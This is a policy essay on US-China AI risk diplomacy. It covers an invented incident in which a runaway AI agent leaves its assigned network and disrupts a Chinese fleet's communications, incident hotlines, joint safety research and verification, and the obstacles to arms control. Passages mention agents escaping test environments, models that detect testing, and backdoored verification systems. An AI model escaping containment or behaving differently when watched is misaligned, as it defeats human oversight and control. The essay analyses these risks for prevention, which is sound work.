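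By minute seven they have traced it to rented servers in Singapore and found that it runs on an American company's model. These facts would fit an American attack, but also a criminal who had bought access to the model, a company's agent that had exceeded its instructions, or a third country that wanted China to blame the United States.

At minute nine, defensive software in the Chinese network automatically starts probing the servers to disable them. American monitors now see a Chinese military program attacking an American-owned cloud service. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University warned of this kind of exchange in September 2026, in proposals described in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). One side mistakes the other's automated defence for an attack and retaliates before anyone understands what happened.

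Without a channel, the fleet commander might conclude that the Americans were blinding the fleet before attacking it. The commander could disperse the ships and switch on their targeting radars. Nearby American ships would detect the radars and prepare to defend themselves. By minute 20, each side would have real evidence that the other was getting ready to fight.

If there is an incident channel, a duty officer in Beijing sends Qi's form at minute 11. Washington acknowledges it three minutes later and says only that it is investigating. Jiang's proposal for a dedicated military hotline would allow this reply, because a government could describe an operation as accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. American officials then ask their cyber forces whether the agent is theirs and telephone the company that runs the model. They send a full answer at minute 32.

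| Item | Beijing, minute 11 | Washington, minute 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Time window | Began 11 minutes ago and continues | Agent left its assigned network 20 minutes before your first failure |
| Affected sector | Military communications | One commercial cloud service |
| Confidence in attribution | Low; servers in Singapore, American model | High; a private customer hired the agent to test a shipping firm's security |
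| Signs of spoofing | None found, but the login details may be stolen | None; the company's records match the customer's |
| Containment | Traffic partly blocked; automated probing switched off | Company will cut off the agent at minute 35 |

The line about containment is the most valuable because Beijing can check it. If the disruption stops at minute 35, the fleet regains communications and the commander no longer has to decide in a hurry. But this proves only that the Americans could stop the agent. They might still have launched it, perhaps to see how the Chinese network would respond, and investigators could spend months on that question.

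The line about the affected sector is more awkward. Beijing could calm Washington by adding that its nuclear command was unaffected, but it might not want to tell a possible attacker what had been hit and missed. If the same links also carried nuclear orders, the reassurance would be false. Qi suggests naming only a broad sector, which would give less away, though it would also leave more unexplained.

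Half an hour is also optimistic, because the American company would have to answer its phone at night and officials would have to be sure that no secret American unit was responsible. An agent might do all its damage in the first minute. The channel would then be useful mainly for discouraging retaliation while both sides worked out what had happened.

For this reason, the American and Chinese experts who published proposals in September would not rely on a channel alone. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid autonomous attacks on nuclear command and also protect energy, finance and healthcare. Neither government has publicly endorsed these limits, which would complement a channel by making it harder for a government to excuse a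 deliberate attack as something its software did by itself.

### Calls that nobody answers

Critics of incident channels point out that Beijing has often refused to use the ones it already has. After Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, it refused to use them and also cancelled regular military meetings on safety at sea. It refused again in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, and later said this was because the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

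Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, thinks the problem goes beyond anger at particular American actions. Junior Chinese officers have little freedom to act on their own, and Freeman says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer". In the invented incident, however, the first message left Beijing after 11 minutes.

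Supporters of the channel can reply that in 2022 and 2023 China was refusing to talk about deliberate acts. China knew why Pelosi had gone to Taiwan and who had shot down the balloon, so it lost little by staying silent to show its displeasure. But if a Chinese network were failing for unknown reasons, Beijing would need information that perhaps only Washington had. Military contacts also resumed after Biden and Xi met in November 2023, which suggests that the refusals were political decisions that leaders could reverse.

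AI might also be different because runaway agents could harm both countries. Chinese officials have long suspected that rules for safe encounters near China's coast mainly help American ships and aircraft keep operating there, when China would prefer them to leave. The Soviet Union had less of this problem because its own navy followed American ships across the world. Runaway agents are more like the Soviet case, since software from either country could escape and damage networks in either.

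Qi's narrow form partly answers Freeman. The leadership could approve the five items in advance and let a duty officer fill them in without taking a position on blame. Regular use would help, and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. Officials could exchange monthly test messages or report minor incidents. Even so, a Chinese officer might hesitate to tell the Americans that a fleet had lost its communications.

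If governments usually answered incident calls, silence would also become stronger evidence of an attack. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 30% chance that an incident is a deliberate American attack, and Washington does not reply. If innocent governments fail to answer 50% of the time and attackers 60%, Beijing should raise its estimate only to 34%. If innocent governments fail to answer only 5% of the time, and the rate for attackers is unchanged, it should raise its estimate to 84%. A government that usually answers therefore has a strong reason to keep answering. But a broken line would also become dangerous, because it could be mistaken for a refusal to answer, so operators have to test it constantly.

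The two countries also have to decide who answers incident messages. A Treasury secretary and a vice-premier responsible for the economy negotiated the AI channel. In China, the Foreign Ministry's arms control department handles AI, while in Washington the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and others share responsibility for it. An economic official who received the message at minute 11 would have to find someone who knew what American cyber forces were doing. The planned memorandum between the two armed forces could solve this problem if it covers AI incidents.

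### Messages that might be lies

A government could launch an attack and then use an incident channel to call it an accident. It could also report an invented incident to learn how the other side investigates, or ask for details to find out which of its own intrusions the other side had noticed. In 1962 Soviet officials used private contacts with the Kennedys to pass on false assurances that Moscow was not putting offensive missiles in Cuba.

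Kennedy agreed to the hotline only months after those contacts had deceived him. Supporters of incident channels would say this was reasonable, because an enemy can lie through an embassy or a newspaper as easily as through a hotline. The receiver can also benefit from a message without believing it, as long as it contains something the receiver can check.

If Beijing again starts with a 30% estimate that the attack was deliberate, a bare denial from Washington should not change it, since guilty and innocent governments would both deny it. Suppose instead that Washington produces matching records and stops the agent at the minute it announced. If innocent governments could do this in 60% of cases, and attackers could fake it convincingly in 15%, the probability of a deliberate attack falls to about 10%. That is low enough for a commander to wait, though Beijing would still want to investigate.

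The reply is weaker for a government about to start a war. Such a government might spend years building a reputation for honest reports and then exploit it once, when a 30-minute delay would matter more than any later trust. A sensible commander would therefore use the time a message gives to check sensors and protect communications, but would not stand down on the message alone.

### Whether limits would follow

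Supporters hope that a channel will make it easier to agree on limits later. Yuyuan Tantian argues that governments cannot understand how the risks are developing unless they keep a record of incidents, and that reports would create one. To file reports, officials would also have to agree on what counts as a serious loss of control, which a limit would need to define anyway. Standards for classifying incidents could be a subject for joint research.

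The Cold War channels came shortly before limits on weapons, but both probably resulted from the same improvement in relations. The hotline memorandum came about six weeks before the treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and the navies' agreement came one day before the 1972 agreements on missiles and missile defences. These gaps are so short that the channels can hardly have caused the limits, which negotiators had been working on for years.

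Abiri welcomes the incident channel as a good first step but notes that it helps only after something has gone wrong. Abiri would next like the two governments to discuss what a developer must do before releasing a powerful system. Such requirements could prevent some of the accidents the channel is meant to explain, but Washington and Beijing would have to impose them on their own companies, which nothing they have agreed so far obliges them to do.

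## The case for joint work on technical AI safety

Some researchers want scientists from rival states to work together on preventing AI accidents and on ways to check each other's claims about their systems. Neither state would have to give up a weapon. American and Soviet scientists did something similar during the Cold War. The main worry is that each side would learn from what the other contributes.

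*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines which kinds of joint work would give away the most to a rival. It divides cooperation into coordination, in which states announce shared aims and pursue them separately, and collaboration, in which they do the work together. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union coordinated when they signed a statement in Seoul in 2024 about using AI for good, because it required no joint work afterwards. American and British government institutes collaborated when they tested a model together before its release.

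### Why rivals share dangerous technology

Bucknall and colleagues give four reasons why a state might cooperate with a rival on an important technology:

- **It cannot manage the danger alone.** In 2024 the United States and China agreed to work together against money laundering through cryptocurrencies.
- **It is safer if the rival has the technology too.** A leading state may then simply give the technology away.
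- **It wants fewer surprises.** Under the Open Skies Treaty, members can fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory, using sensors of an agreed resolution.
- **It cannot afford the project alone.** American and Russian space agencies share the International Space Station. Several rival powers are also paying for the ITER fusion reactor, although that project is nine years behind schedule.

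The first reason fits AI best, because a runaway agent can cross a border as easily as laundered money can. The last fits less well, since American and Chinese companies can each pay for a lot of safety research themselves. Bucknall and colleagues also use the example of the 2024 Lima statement, which they describe as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, but its published wording covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

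Scientists and companies often cooperate for reasons unrelated to national strategy. American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries. In 2017 China overtook Britain as America's largest foreign partner in AI safety research, though most American papers on the subject have no foreign co-author.

Microsoft's research laboratory in China, founded in 1998, shows how the United States and China can both gain from joint work. In 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, which greatly advanced AI around the world. The laboratory's first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded a leading Chinese AI company. Americans who want both countries to prosper would call this a success, though those who want to preserve the American lead might not.

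### Locks for a rival's weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from detonating until someone enters a code. It protects against use by a rogue officer or a thief. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for these locks with the Soviet Union.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studies such transfers in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). Bucknall and colleagues, who take the case from Ding, think this one was possible because both governments could see the benefit of preventing an accidental war, and because the early locks were simple enough for the Americans to explain without revealing sensitive details of their weapons.

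A more complicated weapon lock would be harder to share, because the engineers might have to discuss the weapon itself. They would then need to know each other well enough to judge what they could safely say. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) similarly concludes that earlier contact between specialists can be critical to later cooperation.

The Americans also didn't need to verify that the Soviets had installed the locks, because the United States was no worse off if the Soviets ignored the designs. Some AI safeguards might work the same way. Bucknall and colleagues suggest sharing techniques that stop an AI system from copying or improving itself without human approval, as long as the techniques reveal no commercial or military secrets.

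AI safeguards are harder to separate from the dangerous technology than a lock is from a bomb. A method for controlling a model may also make the model more useful, whereas a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. RAND therefore thinks it may be safer for the United States to avoid technical cooperation with China and instead discuss incident reporting or procedures for managing risk.

### Two nuclear tests in 1988

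The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but for years the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to verify it. Foreign seismographs could detect a large test but could not measure the size of the explosion exactly, because the strength of the signal depended partly on the surrounding rock.

The American government preferred a method called CORRTEX. Engineers bury a cable close to the bomb, and the shock wave crushes it as it spreads. The faster the cable shortens, the larger the explosion. This is more accurate than monitoring from abroad, but it requires a rival's engineers to work next to a nuclear weapon.

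In 1987 specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories joined the diplomats in Geneva. They proposed settling the argument with what became the Joint Verification Experiment. According to Lab-to-Lab's *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*, part of an archive on cooperation between American and Russian nuclear laboratories, the foreign ministers signed the agreement in Moscow on 30 May 1988. Each country would explode one bomb at its own test site, and both teams would measure the explosion with their own equipment.

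The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August, and the second followed in September at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan. The Nevada test cost $25 million and its only purpose was to demonstrate the monitoring equipment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. When a huge American military transport aircraft landed at Semipalatinsk, a local resident reportedly asked whether this was war. The Soviets let the Americans bring their own drilling rig there and bore a hole to their own specifications.

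The Americans also used the experiment to promote their preferred method. In a statement published by the Reagan Library (1988), the White House said it hoped to give the Soviet Union the information it needed to accept the routine use of CORRTEX. The two governments then agreed on verification procedures, and the treaty came into force in 1990.

Several participants thought the personal contacts mattered more than the measurements. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, says so in Lab-to-Lab's *Joint Verification Experiment*. Shaner, in *The Joint Verification Experiments as a Global Non-Proliferation Exercise*, credits the contacts with building trust between the two countries' weapons scientists. Both accounts are the memories of people who were proud of their work. Troy Wade, who took part in the negotiations, is less sentimental in the Nevada Test Site Oral History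 Project's *Interview with Troy Wade* (2004). He recalls that the visitors caused tension among the workers at the site and that both delegations included intelligence agents.

The experiment probably did more to bring a limit into force than the 1963 hotline did, because the treaty already existed and a technical dispute was holding it up. But it could hardly have happened without the improvement in relations after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, and the goodwill did not last. Both governments sent delegations to Nevada for the 25th anniversary in 2013, but neither officially marked the 30th in 2018.

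American cooperation with China on nuclear security has followed a similar course. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes how Stanford University worked with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020, partly on protection against nuclear and radiological terrorism. In 2016 the two countries opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing. Both governments feared terrorism, but strategic competition has since stopped their official work, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026). NTI helped to organise a meeting of experts at the centre in July 2026.

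### Four risks in four kinds of work

Bucknall and colleagues name four ways in which joint work on AI safety could go wrong:

1. It could advance everyone's AI capabilities, including dangerous ones.
2. It could help the rival more. This matters most to the country in the lead, which has more to give away.
3. It could expose secrets. To study whether AI could shut down a country's power grid, for instance, researchers might have to tell a possible attacker how the grid works.
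4. It could give a partner an opening for harm, such as a chance to hide a backdoor in shared software.

They then judge how far each risk applies to four kinds of work that governments or experts have already begun or proposed. Verification mechanisms are technical methods for checking claims about AI systems, chips or data centres. Protocols are written procedures and standards. Infrastructure means shared computers and software for research. Evaluations are tests of what a model can do and how safely it behaves.

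| Area | Advances everyone's capabilities | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

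Shared infrastructure is risky because people can use it for other things. One partner could train a hacking model on a computing cluster built for safety experiments, although the other partners might notice.

Evaluations are risky to share because testers have to find out the most a model can do. Researchers discovered, for example, that models solved many problems better when told to "think step by step", and developers have since built this instruction into some products. A country that shared its best methods for testing dangerous abilities might teach its rival how to bring those abilities out. Tests for biological or nuclear dangers could also reveal specialist knowledge about the weapons themselves.

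The risk can vary more within an area than between areas, so a government would need to assess each project separately. Bucknall and colleagues see little danger in jointly testing whether models produce false or biased content. They also think countries can safely share general testing software, such as the British government's Inspect. But a verification project that required detailed knowledge of the latest chips could expose valuable secrets, even though verification gets better ratings overall.

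### Proving how much computing a training run used

Verification is well suited to joint work because it usually means checking a claim that a developer has already made. The partners can agree in advance what they will measure and keep everything else hidden, much as the Open Skies Treaty restricts the sensors an aircraft can carry. Measuring how much computing power a company used to train a model also doesn't show anyone how to build a better one.

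Suppose a company declares that it trained a model on 10,000 chips for 90 days. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and ran at 40% of that rate on average, the training run used about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Tamper-resistant counters could record how many operations each chip performed, and an inspector could compare the total with the company's declaration without seeing the model or its training data.

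The difficulty is accounting for every chip. A company that secretly kept another 1,000 of the same chips could repeat the training run in 900 days, and accurate counters on the declared chips would not detect it. Bucknall and colleagues therefore suggest combining measurements on the chips with other checks, such as inspecting some chip shipments.

Spot checks are more likely to catch large violations than small ones. If a country diverts 20 out of 1,000 shipments and inspectors trace 100 at random, they have an 88% chance of finding at least one diverted shipment. If the country diverts only two, the chance falls to 19%. A limit that a country could break only with a very large number of chips would therefore be much easier to check than one it could break with a few.

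Bucknall and colleagues worry that a partner could sabotage a jointly built verification system with a backdoor that makes its own violations look like compliance. They suggest developing the system in public and paying outsiders to find flaws, which would also help convince each side that the other had not rigged it. Inspectors in a data centre could still learn about its security systems or the weaknesses of its hardware. Some proposed devices would reduce this risk because they don't require detailed knowledge of the chip they monitor.

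When Bucknall and colleagues wrote, methods for verifying computing use were at an early stage. Researchers were also working on ways to prove that a developer had trained a model on a particular set of data, and on audits whose results outsiders could check. Mathematical proofs have long been used to show that ordinary software meets its specification, but these methods were inadequate for language models and for complex agents that interact with people.

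### Agreeing on what counts as an incident

Protocols get the lowest ratings because they consist mostly of what everyone already knows. With a common definition of an AI incident, for example, countries could compare their records, and the officials running the incident channel would know what to report. Existing public databases rely on news articles, so they miss incidents that companies keep quiet.

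If an AI agent tries to leave its test environment and a safeguard stops it, one country might record a serious attempt to escape human control, while another records a successful test. If they compared annual totals, the country that recorded incidents more carefully could appear to have the more dangerous AI. They could agree on how to count such cases without describing the agent or the safeguard.

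Agreement can be difficult even where the risk is low. Governments and companies often use technical standards to favour their own products. Bucknall and colleagues give examples involving China, though they regard Chinese misuse of the process as exceptional. Governments could also disagree over what counts as an AI incident. China's security minister lists AI-generated political rumours first among the dangers of AI, and American officials would probably object to counting them as safety incidents.

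### What the ratings leave out

The ratings measure only risk, so they cannot show which work is most worth doing. Suppose a shared protocol reduces a country's security by one unit and improves safety by two, while a joint evaluation reduces security by five and improves safety by ten. The evaluation is riskier, but its net gain is five units instead of one. The numbers are invented, but protocols may well be low-risk partly because the partners tell each other so little, which could also limit the benefits.

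Bucknall and colleagues based their ratings on argument, without measuring how much information leaked from earlier joint projects or how much faster anyone's AI improved as a result. Two people could disagree about whether the same project's risk was minimal or moderate, and the method has no way to resolve the disagreement.

They may also lean towards cooperation, since Siddiqui and another contributor worked for the Safe AI Forum, which runs dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists. It counts in their favour that they rated some popular proposals as riskier, but a government should still have its own security specialists examine a project before relying on the ratings.

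### When safety makes AI more useful

Research on safety can also make AI more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains it to give more of the kind they prefer. The technique makes a model less likely to do harm but also better at following instructions, including harmful ones. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) adds that research on how models work seems to have helped developers build models that can handle longer texts.

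This objection is particularly serious for military AI. Many Chinese specialists doubt that AI is reliable enough for war. If American researchers helped to make it more reliable, they would remove one of the PLA's reasons for caution, and software that Americans find destabilising could reach Chinese ships sooner. Chinese researchers who helped to make American systems more reliable would run the same risk.

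Guest and Williams reply that some safety research does little to make AI more useful. They recommend sharing work on how to detect unusual behaviour and how to stop systems from seeking power. They also suggest studying what happens when several AI systems interact. In the "flash crash" of 2010, for example, fairly simple trading programs disrupted financial markets in a way none of their owners intended. The programs in such an accident may belong to different companies or countries, so no one can easily prevent it alone.

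They concede that many other safety insights would help a rival build better AI, at least a little, and they don't say how to weigh this against the benefits. The disagreement is about how much a country's lead is worth. Suppose a country would lose 100 units in a major AI accident abroad, and sharing a safety method reduces the chance of the accident from 3% to 2%. Sharing is worth one unit, so if it also shortens the country's lead by a month, it makes sense only if that month is worth less than one unit. Someone who thinks AI will give the leader a decisive advantage will value the month very highly, while someone who expects steady competition may value it very little.

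Secrets can also leak indirectly. If an American company tells Chinese experts that it has begun testing whether its models could help with biological weapons, the experts may infer that its latest model has become dangerous in that respect. Even a sudden increase in general precautions could reveal a breakthrough. Guest and Williams therefore favour topics that experts can discuss using public information, such as how to organise outside audits, how different countries regulate AI, and which research results both sides should take seriously. This makes the discussions safer but excludes the unpublished findings that might be most useful.

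### From statements to a research agenda

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have brought together senior Chinese and Western scientists since 2023. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists meetings in Oxford, Beijing, Venice and, in July 2025, Shanghai. At the 2024 Beijing meeting, the scientists proposed red lines against developing AI that could copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power or deceive its creators.

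The scientists then considered how governments could enforce these lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), issued in Venice, calls for independent research on verification. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* explains that developers would have to show their own country's authorities that their systems would not cross the red lines. Neither China nor the United States would have to admit the other's inspectors to its laboratories, but each would have to trust the other's regulator unless the verification research succeeded.

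These statements count as coordination in Bucknall and colleagues' sense, because the scientists agreed on aims without starting a joint research project. They are good evidence that leading scientists in both countries share some fears about AI, but weak evidence of what their governments would accept.

A larger group, of more than 100 experts from 11 countries, set out shared research priorities in the first Singapore Consensus in 2025, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports the results of a second meeting, held on 18 and 19 May 2026, a few days after Trump visited Xi in Beijing. The contributors included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, though all took part as individuals.

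The contributors' priorities include testing models that can detect when they are being tested, and the safety of open-weight models. They want developers to find out, before releasing an open-weight model, what it could do if someone deliberately retrained it to cause harm. They also want safeguards that people can't easily remove after release. China has released many of the leading open-weight models and Americans fear their misuse, so both countries have a reason to support this work.

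Casper and Mindermann say that agreeing on research priorities and sharing much of what is learned often serves everyone at "little to no competitive cost". They cite Bucknall and colleagues to argue that rivals often have a mutual interest in research on AI's risks, but that study did not measure the benefits and found that some kinds of joint work carried moderate risks. Harder tests of AI's hacking ability, which the Singapore agenda includes, are among the more sensitive kinds of joint work. Several people, including Mindermann, contributed to both the study and the agenda, so neither is independent support for the other.

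The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), written with the help of more than 100 experts, summarises the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks. Twenty-nine countries nominated members of its advisory panel, but the experts had full control of the content. Such a review can give negotiators a common set of facts, and it discloses few secrets because it mostly draws on published research.

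### An exchange without bargaining

The American policy analysts MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, propose starting modestly, with regular meetings where technical experts from both governments compare how they identify and reduce a few specific risks. Neither side would have to make concessions in return for the other's actions.

MacCarthy and Schonander disagree with Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who hopes for agreements that would place some constraints on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI. The analyst Paul Triolo suggested that the talks could define red lines and set up a way to manage crises, but they think this is too ambitious, at least for the start of the talks. They would consider red lines only after the two sides had gradually built some trust.

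Proponents of joint work cite the Lima statement on nuclear weapons as a precedent. In their view, the United States and China each already wanted to keep people in control of these weapons for their own reasons, so they negotiated only when and how to announce it. An exchange about AI safety could work similarly. If American experts described a good way to test an AI model for dangerous abilities, China might adopt it because it wanted safer AI at home, without waiting for an American concession.

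The experts would begin with three dangers: cyberattacks, help with making or using biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable AI that could cause catastrophic damage to infrastructure. They could compare ways of testing models before release and keeping them under control. MacCarthy and Schonander would exclude export controls and Chinese access to American models from the talks. They would let the experts discuss how to make open-source models safer, but not whether China should stop releasing them.

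MacCarthy and Schonander also want each delegation to combine senior officials with people who understand the technology. At the Geneva talks in 2024, the United States sent a team of technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted towards politics and trade.

Their plan is easy to begin because neither side has to trust the other's promises. Brookings (2026) similarly says its unofficial talks with Tsinghua have lasted because of mutual interest rather than mutual trust. But an exchange with no obligations gives each government an incentive to listen carefully and say little. Two of the dangers MacCarthy and Schonander put first, hacking and weapons, are also the ones where Bucknall and colleagues think shared evaluations would reveal the most.

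MacCarthy and Schonander's July 2026 proposal was too pessimistic in one respect. Only about ten weeks later, the two governments announced an incident channel close to what Triolo had suggested. This doesn't prove that formal limits are within reach, but it suggests that the governments can agree on other things before finishing a long period of technical exchange.

On the Chinese side, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's security centre similarly proposes a joint technical working group that would meet regularly to discuss how to test models, classify risks and report incidents (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). Xiao complains that Beijing has asked for serious technical talks without publishing an agenda, which has left the United States to propose much of what the two sides might discuss.

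Both countries' scientists would also need somewhere to talk without damaging their careers. Xiao suggests meeting online or in third countries, and says researchers should not have to worry that attending will make later travel harder. Distrust also extends to software. After China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, Alibaba banned its staff from using the model. If a company won't use a rival country's software in its offices, its government is unlikely to accept that software in a system for verifying an agreement.

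### Joint research and military limits

Most of this work is about general-purpose AI, not the military software that the three states fear most. A verified count of computing use could support a limit on training the largest models, because such training needs thousands of chips. The count could not show whether the PLA had later put a model on a warship, or whether the US Air Force was using one to look for missile launchers. Copying a trained model takes very little computing, and a program that recognises trucks in satellite images may need only a small training run. Checking for those uses would require access to military systems, and inspecting them can itself be dangerous.

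Safety controls similar to permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, may be a better subject for military cooperation. A state might publish a design that prevents software from sending a launch order unless two officers enter separate codes, or that makes an autonomous weapon stop attacking when it leaves its assigned area. The state would benefit if a rival adopted the design and would lose little if the rival ignored it. Such controls could reduce the danger of an accident or an unauthorised attack, but they would not address the Chinese fear that an American president might order a first strike.

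The Joint Verification Experiment took place 14 years after the two governments had signed a limit on nuclear tests. No such limit exists yet for military AI, so scientists do not know exactly what they would have to verify. They could still start developing methods for checking computing use and find out which ones their rivals would trust. If Washington and Beijing later wanted a limit on the largest training runs, they might avoid some of the delays that the test ban treaty faced.

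## The case that limits will not be agreed or will not hold

In the Joint Verification Experiment, each government let a rival's engineers work next to one of its nuclear weapons. Sceptics doubt that any government would give a rival similar access to its military software, or that either side wants a limit enough to try. Some sceptics would rely on threats rather than agreed limits.

### Inspections that reveal too much

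States seldom agree to limit arms, even though an agreement could preserve the balance of power without the cost of an arms race. Coe and Vaynman (2019), who examine the reasons in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, put military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion, about 2.2% of world output.

Coe and Vaynman think fear of cheating, the usual explanation for why rivals fail to agree on limits, can't be the only reason, because a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. But inspectors would also see things they did not come to check, such as how a base is defended or how few shells are in its stores.

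An agreement therefore needs monitoring that reveals enough to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather use the information to attack or build up its own forces. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both conditions.

For example, suppose a state gains 60 units if it cheats successfully and loses 40 if inspectors catch it. The chance that they catch it equals the share of its military sites that it opens to them. The inspecting state would lose 40 units if it attacked without having seen any sites, but each percentage point of sites it has seen improves that result by one unit.

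| Sites open to inspectors | Expected gain from cheating | Inspecting state's gain from attacking | The same gain if inspections reveal half as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | −20 | −30 |
| 40% | 20 | 0 | −20 |
| 60% | 0 | 20 | −10 |
| 80% | −20 | 40 | 0 |

Cheating stops being worthwhile only when at least 60% of the sites are open to inspection, but attacking becomes worthwhile once inspectors have seen more than 40%, so no agreement is possible. If better procedures halved what inspectors learned at each site, attacking would become worthwhile only above 80%, and any level between 60% and 80% would work.

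A less ambitious limit can also help. Coe and Vaynman point out that cheating matters less when a state may keep a hundred nuclear weapons than when it may keep none. If the gain from successful cheating fell from 60 units to 20, opening a third of the sites would be enough to deter cheating, and the original inspections would be safe.

Inspections can lead a state to conclude wrongly that its rival is hiding weapons, as happened with Iraq. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. But it continued to obstruct inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at sites of the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes but also guarded Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had placed agents in inspection teams. American officials took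 the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

The same reasoning explains why the great powers agreed to limit battleships in 1922 but never aircraft. Spies could watch a battleship under construction for years. Aircraft factories could switch from airliners to bombers, so limits on aircraft would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have exposed what the head of its navy called the "bareness of the cupboard".

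Coe and Vaynman rely largely on what officials wrote at the time, and an official who dislikes an agreement can always object that it would give away secrets. In the mid-1980s, Soviet leaders decided that their generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Some of the secrecy that prevents agreements may therefore be unnecessary, although a rival cannot easily tell which part.

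### Military software that looks civilian

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe apply this reasoning to dual-use technology, which has both military and civilian uses. Almost every weapon has some civilian counterpart, so they ask how easily an outsider can tell the two apart and how widely each side uses the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when the two are hard to tell apart, and they would see more besides what they came to check when the technology is widely used.

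| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: several treaties | Warships: limits that spies could check |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear fuel production: intrusive inspections | Anti-satellite weapons, cyber weapons and drones: hardly any limits |

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where a technology's civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is present everywhere. Inspections are then necessary to check compliance, but dangerous because they could reveal a lot about a state's armed forces. Nuclear fuel plants also have to be inspected from the inside, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. Governments accept those inspections because a fuel plant reveals little about their armies.

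The United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to restrict anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. The Americans could not find an acceptable way to prove that it wasn't one. Inspections might have settled the matter, but in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal too much about American satellites. The two governments signed a treaty on missiles in 1987, so bad relations can't be the only reason the satellite talks failed.

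The same problem is worse for military AI, because a program that finds missile launchers may differ from one that counts lorries only in the examples used to train it. A navy could also show inspectors a ship without the forbidden software, then install it the next day. To be sure what a program does, inspectors might need its code, its training data and the equipment it runs on.

Inspectors would learn much more than whether a state was complying, because armed forces use AI in sensing, command, maintenance and supply. An inspector who examined the decision-support software in a Chinese missile headquarters might discover which sensors it relies on, how to deceive it and where the launchers go. For a country whose deterrent depends on hiding those launchers, this could be worse than having no agreement. Companies would also object to showing a foreign government the models they sell.

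The data centres that train the largest models are easier to find because of their size and heat, but a satellite image of one doesn't show whether the model being trained is for a chatbot or a weapon.

Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel", in which leading states and companies would agree to make military AI recognisable, for instance by giving it distinct hardware or a watermark. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to valuable markets. Marking military AI could help an honest state show that its civilian products are harmless, but a dishonest state could leave the mark off its secret military software. Its rivals would still have to find military software that looks civilian.

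### What each side would have to give up

Governments might also reject a limit even if inspectors could check it. The American defence research institute NIPP (2026) doubts that hostile states will restrict "the capabilities they deem critical to their political goals". AI that finds targets is a good example of such a capability, because the United States and China both want it as much as they fear it.

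The leader and the follower are also likely to want different limits. A freeze would preserve the leader's advantage, so the follower would have reason to refuse it. The leader would have little reason to accept a common ceiling slightly above its present level, because that would let the follower catch up. Trump's reluctance to add guardrails and China's refusal to negotiate over its smaller nuclear arsenal both fit this pattern.

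Two governments may hold out for better terms even when both would benefit from an agreement. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that experts can't usefully work out how to enforce an agreement until both sides are willing to make one. At present they do not seem willing.

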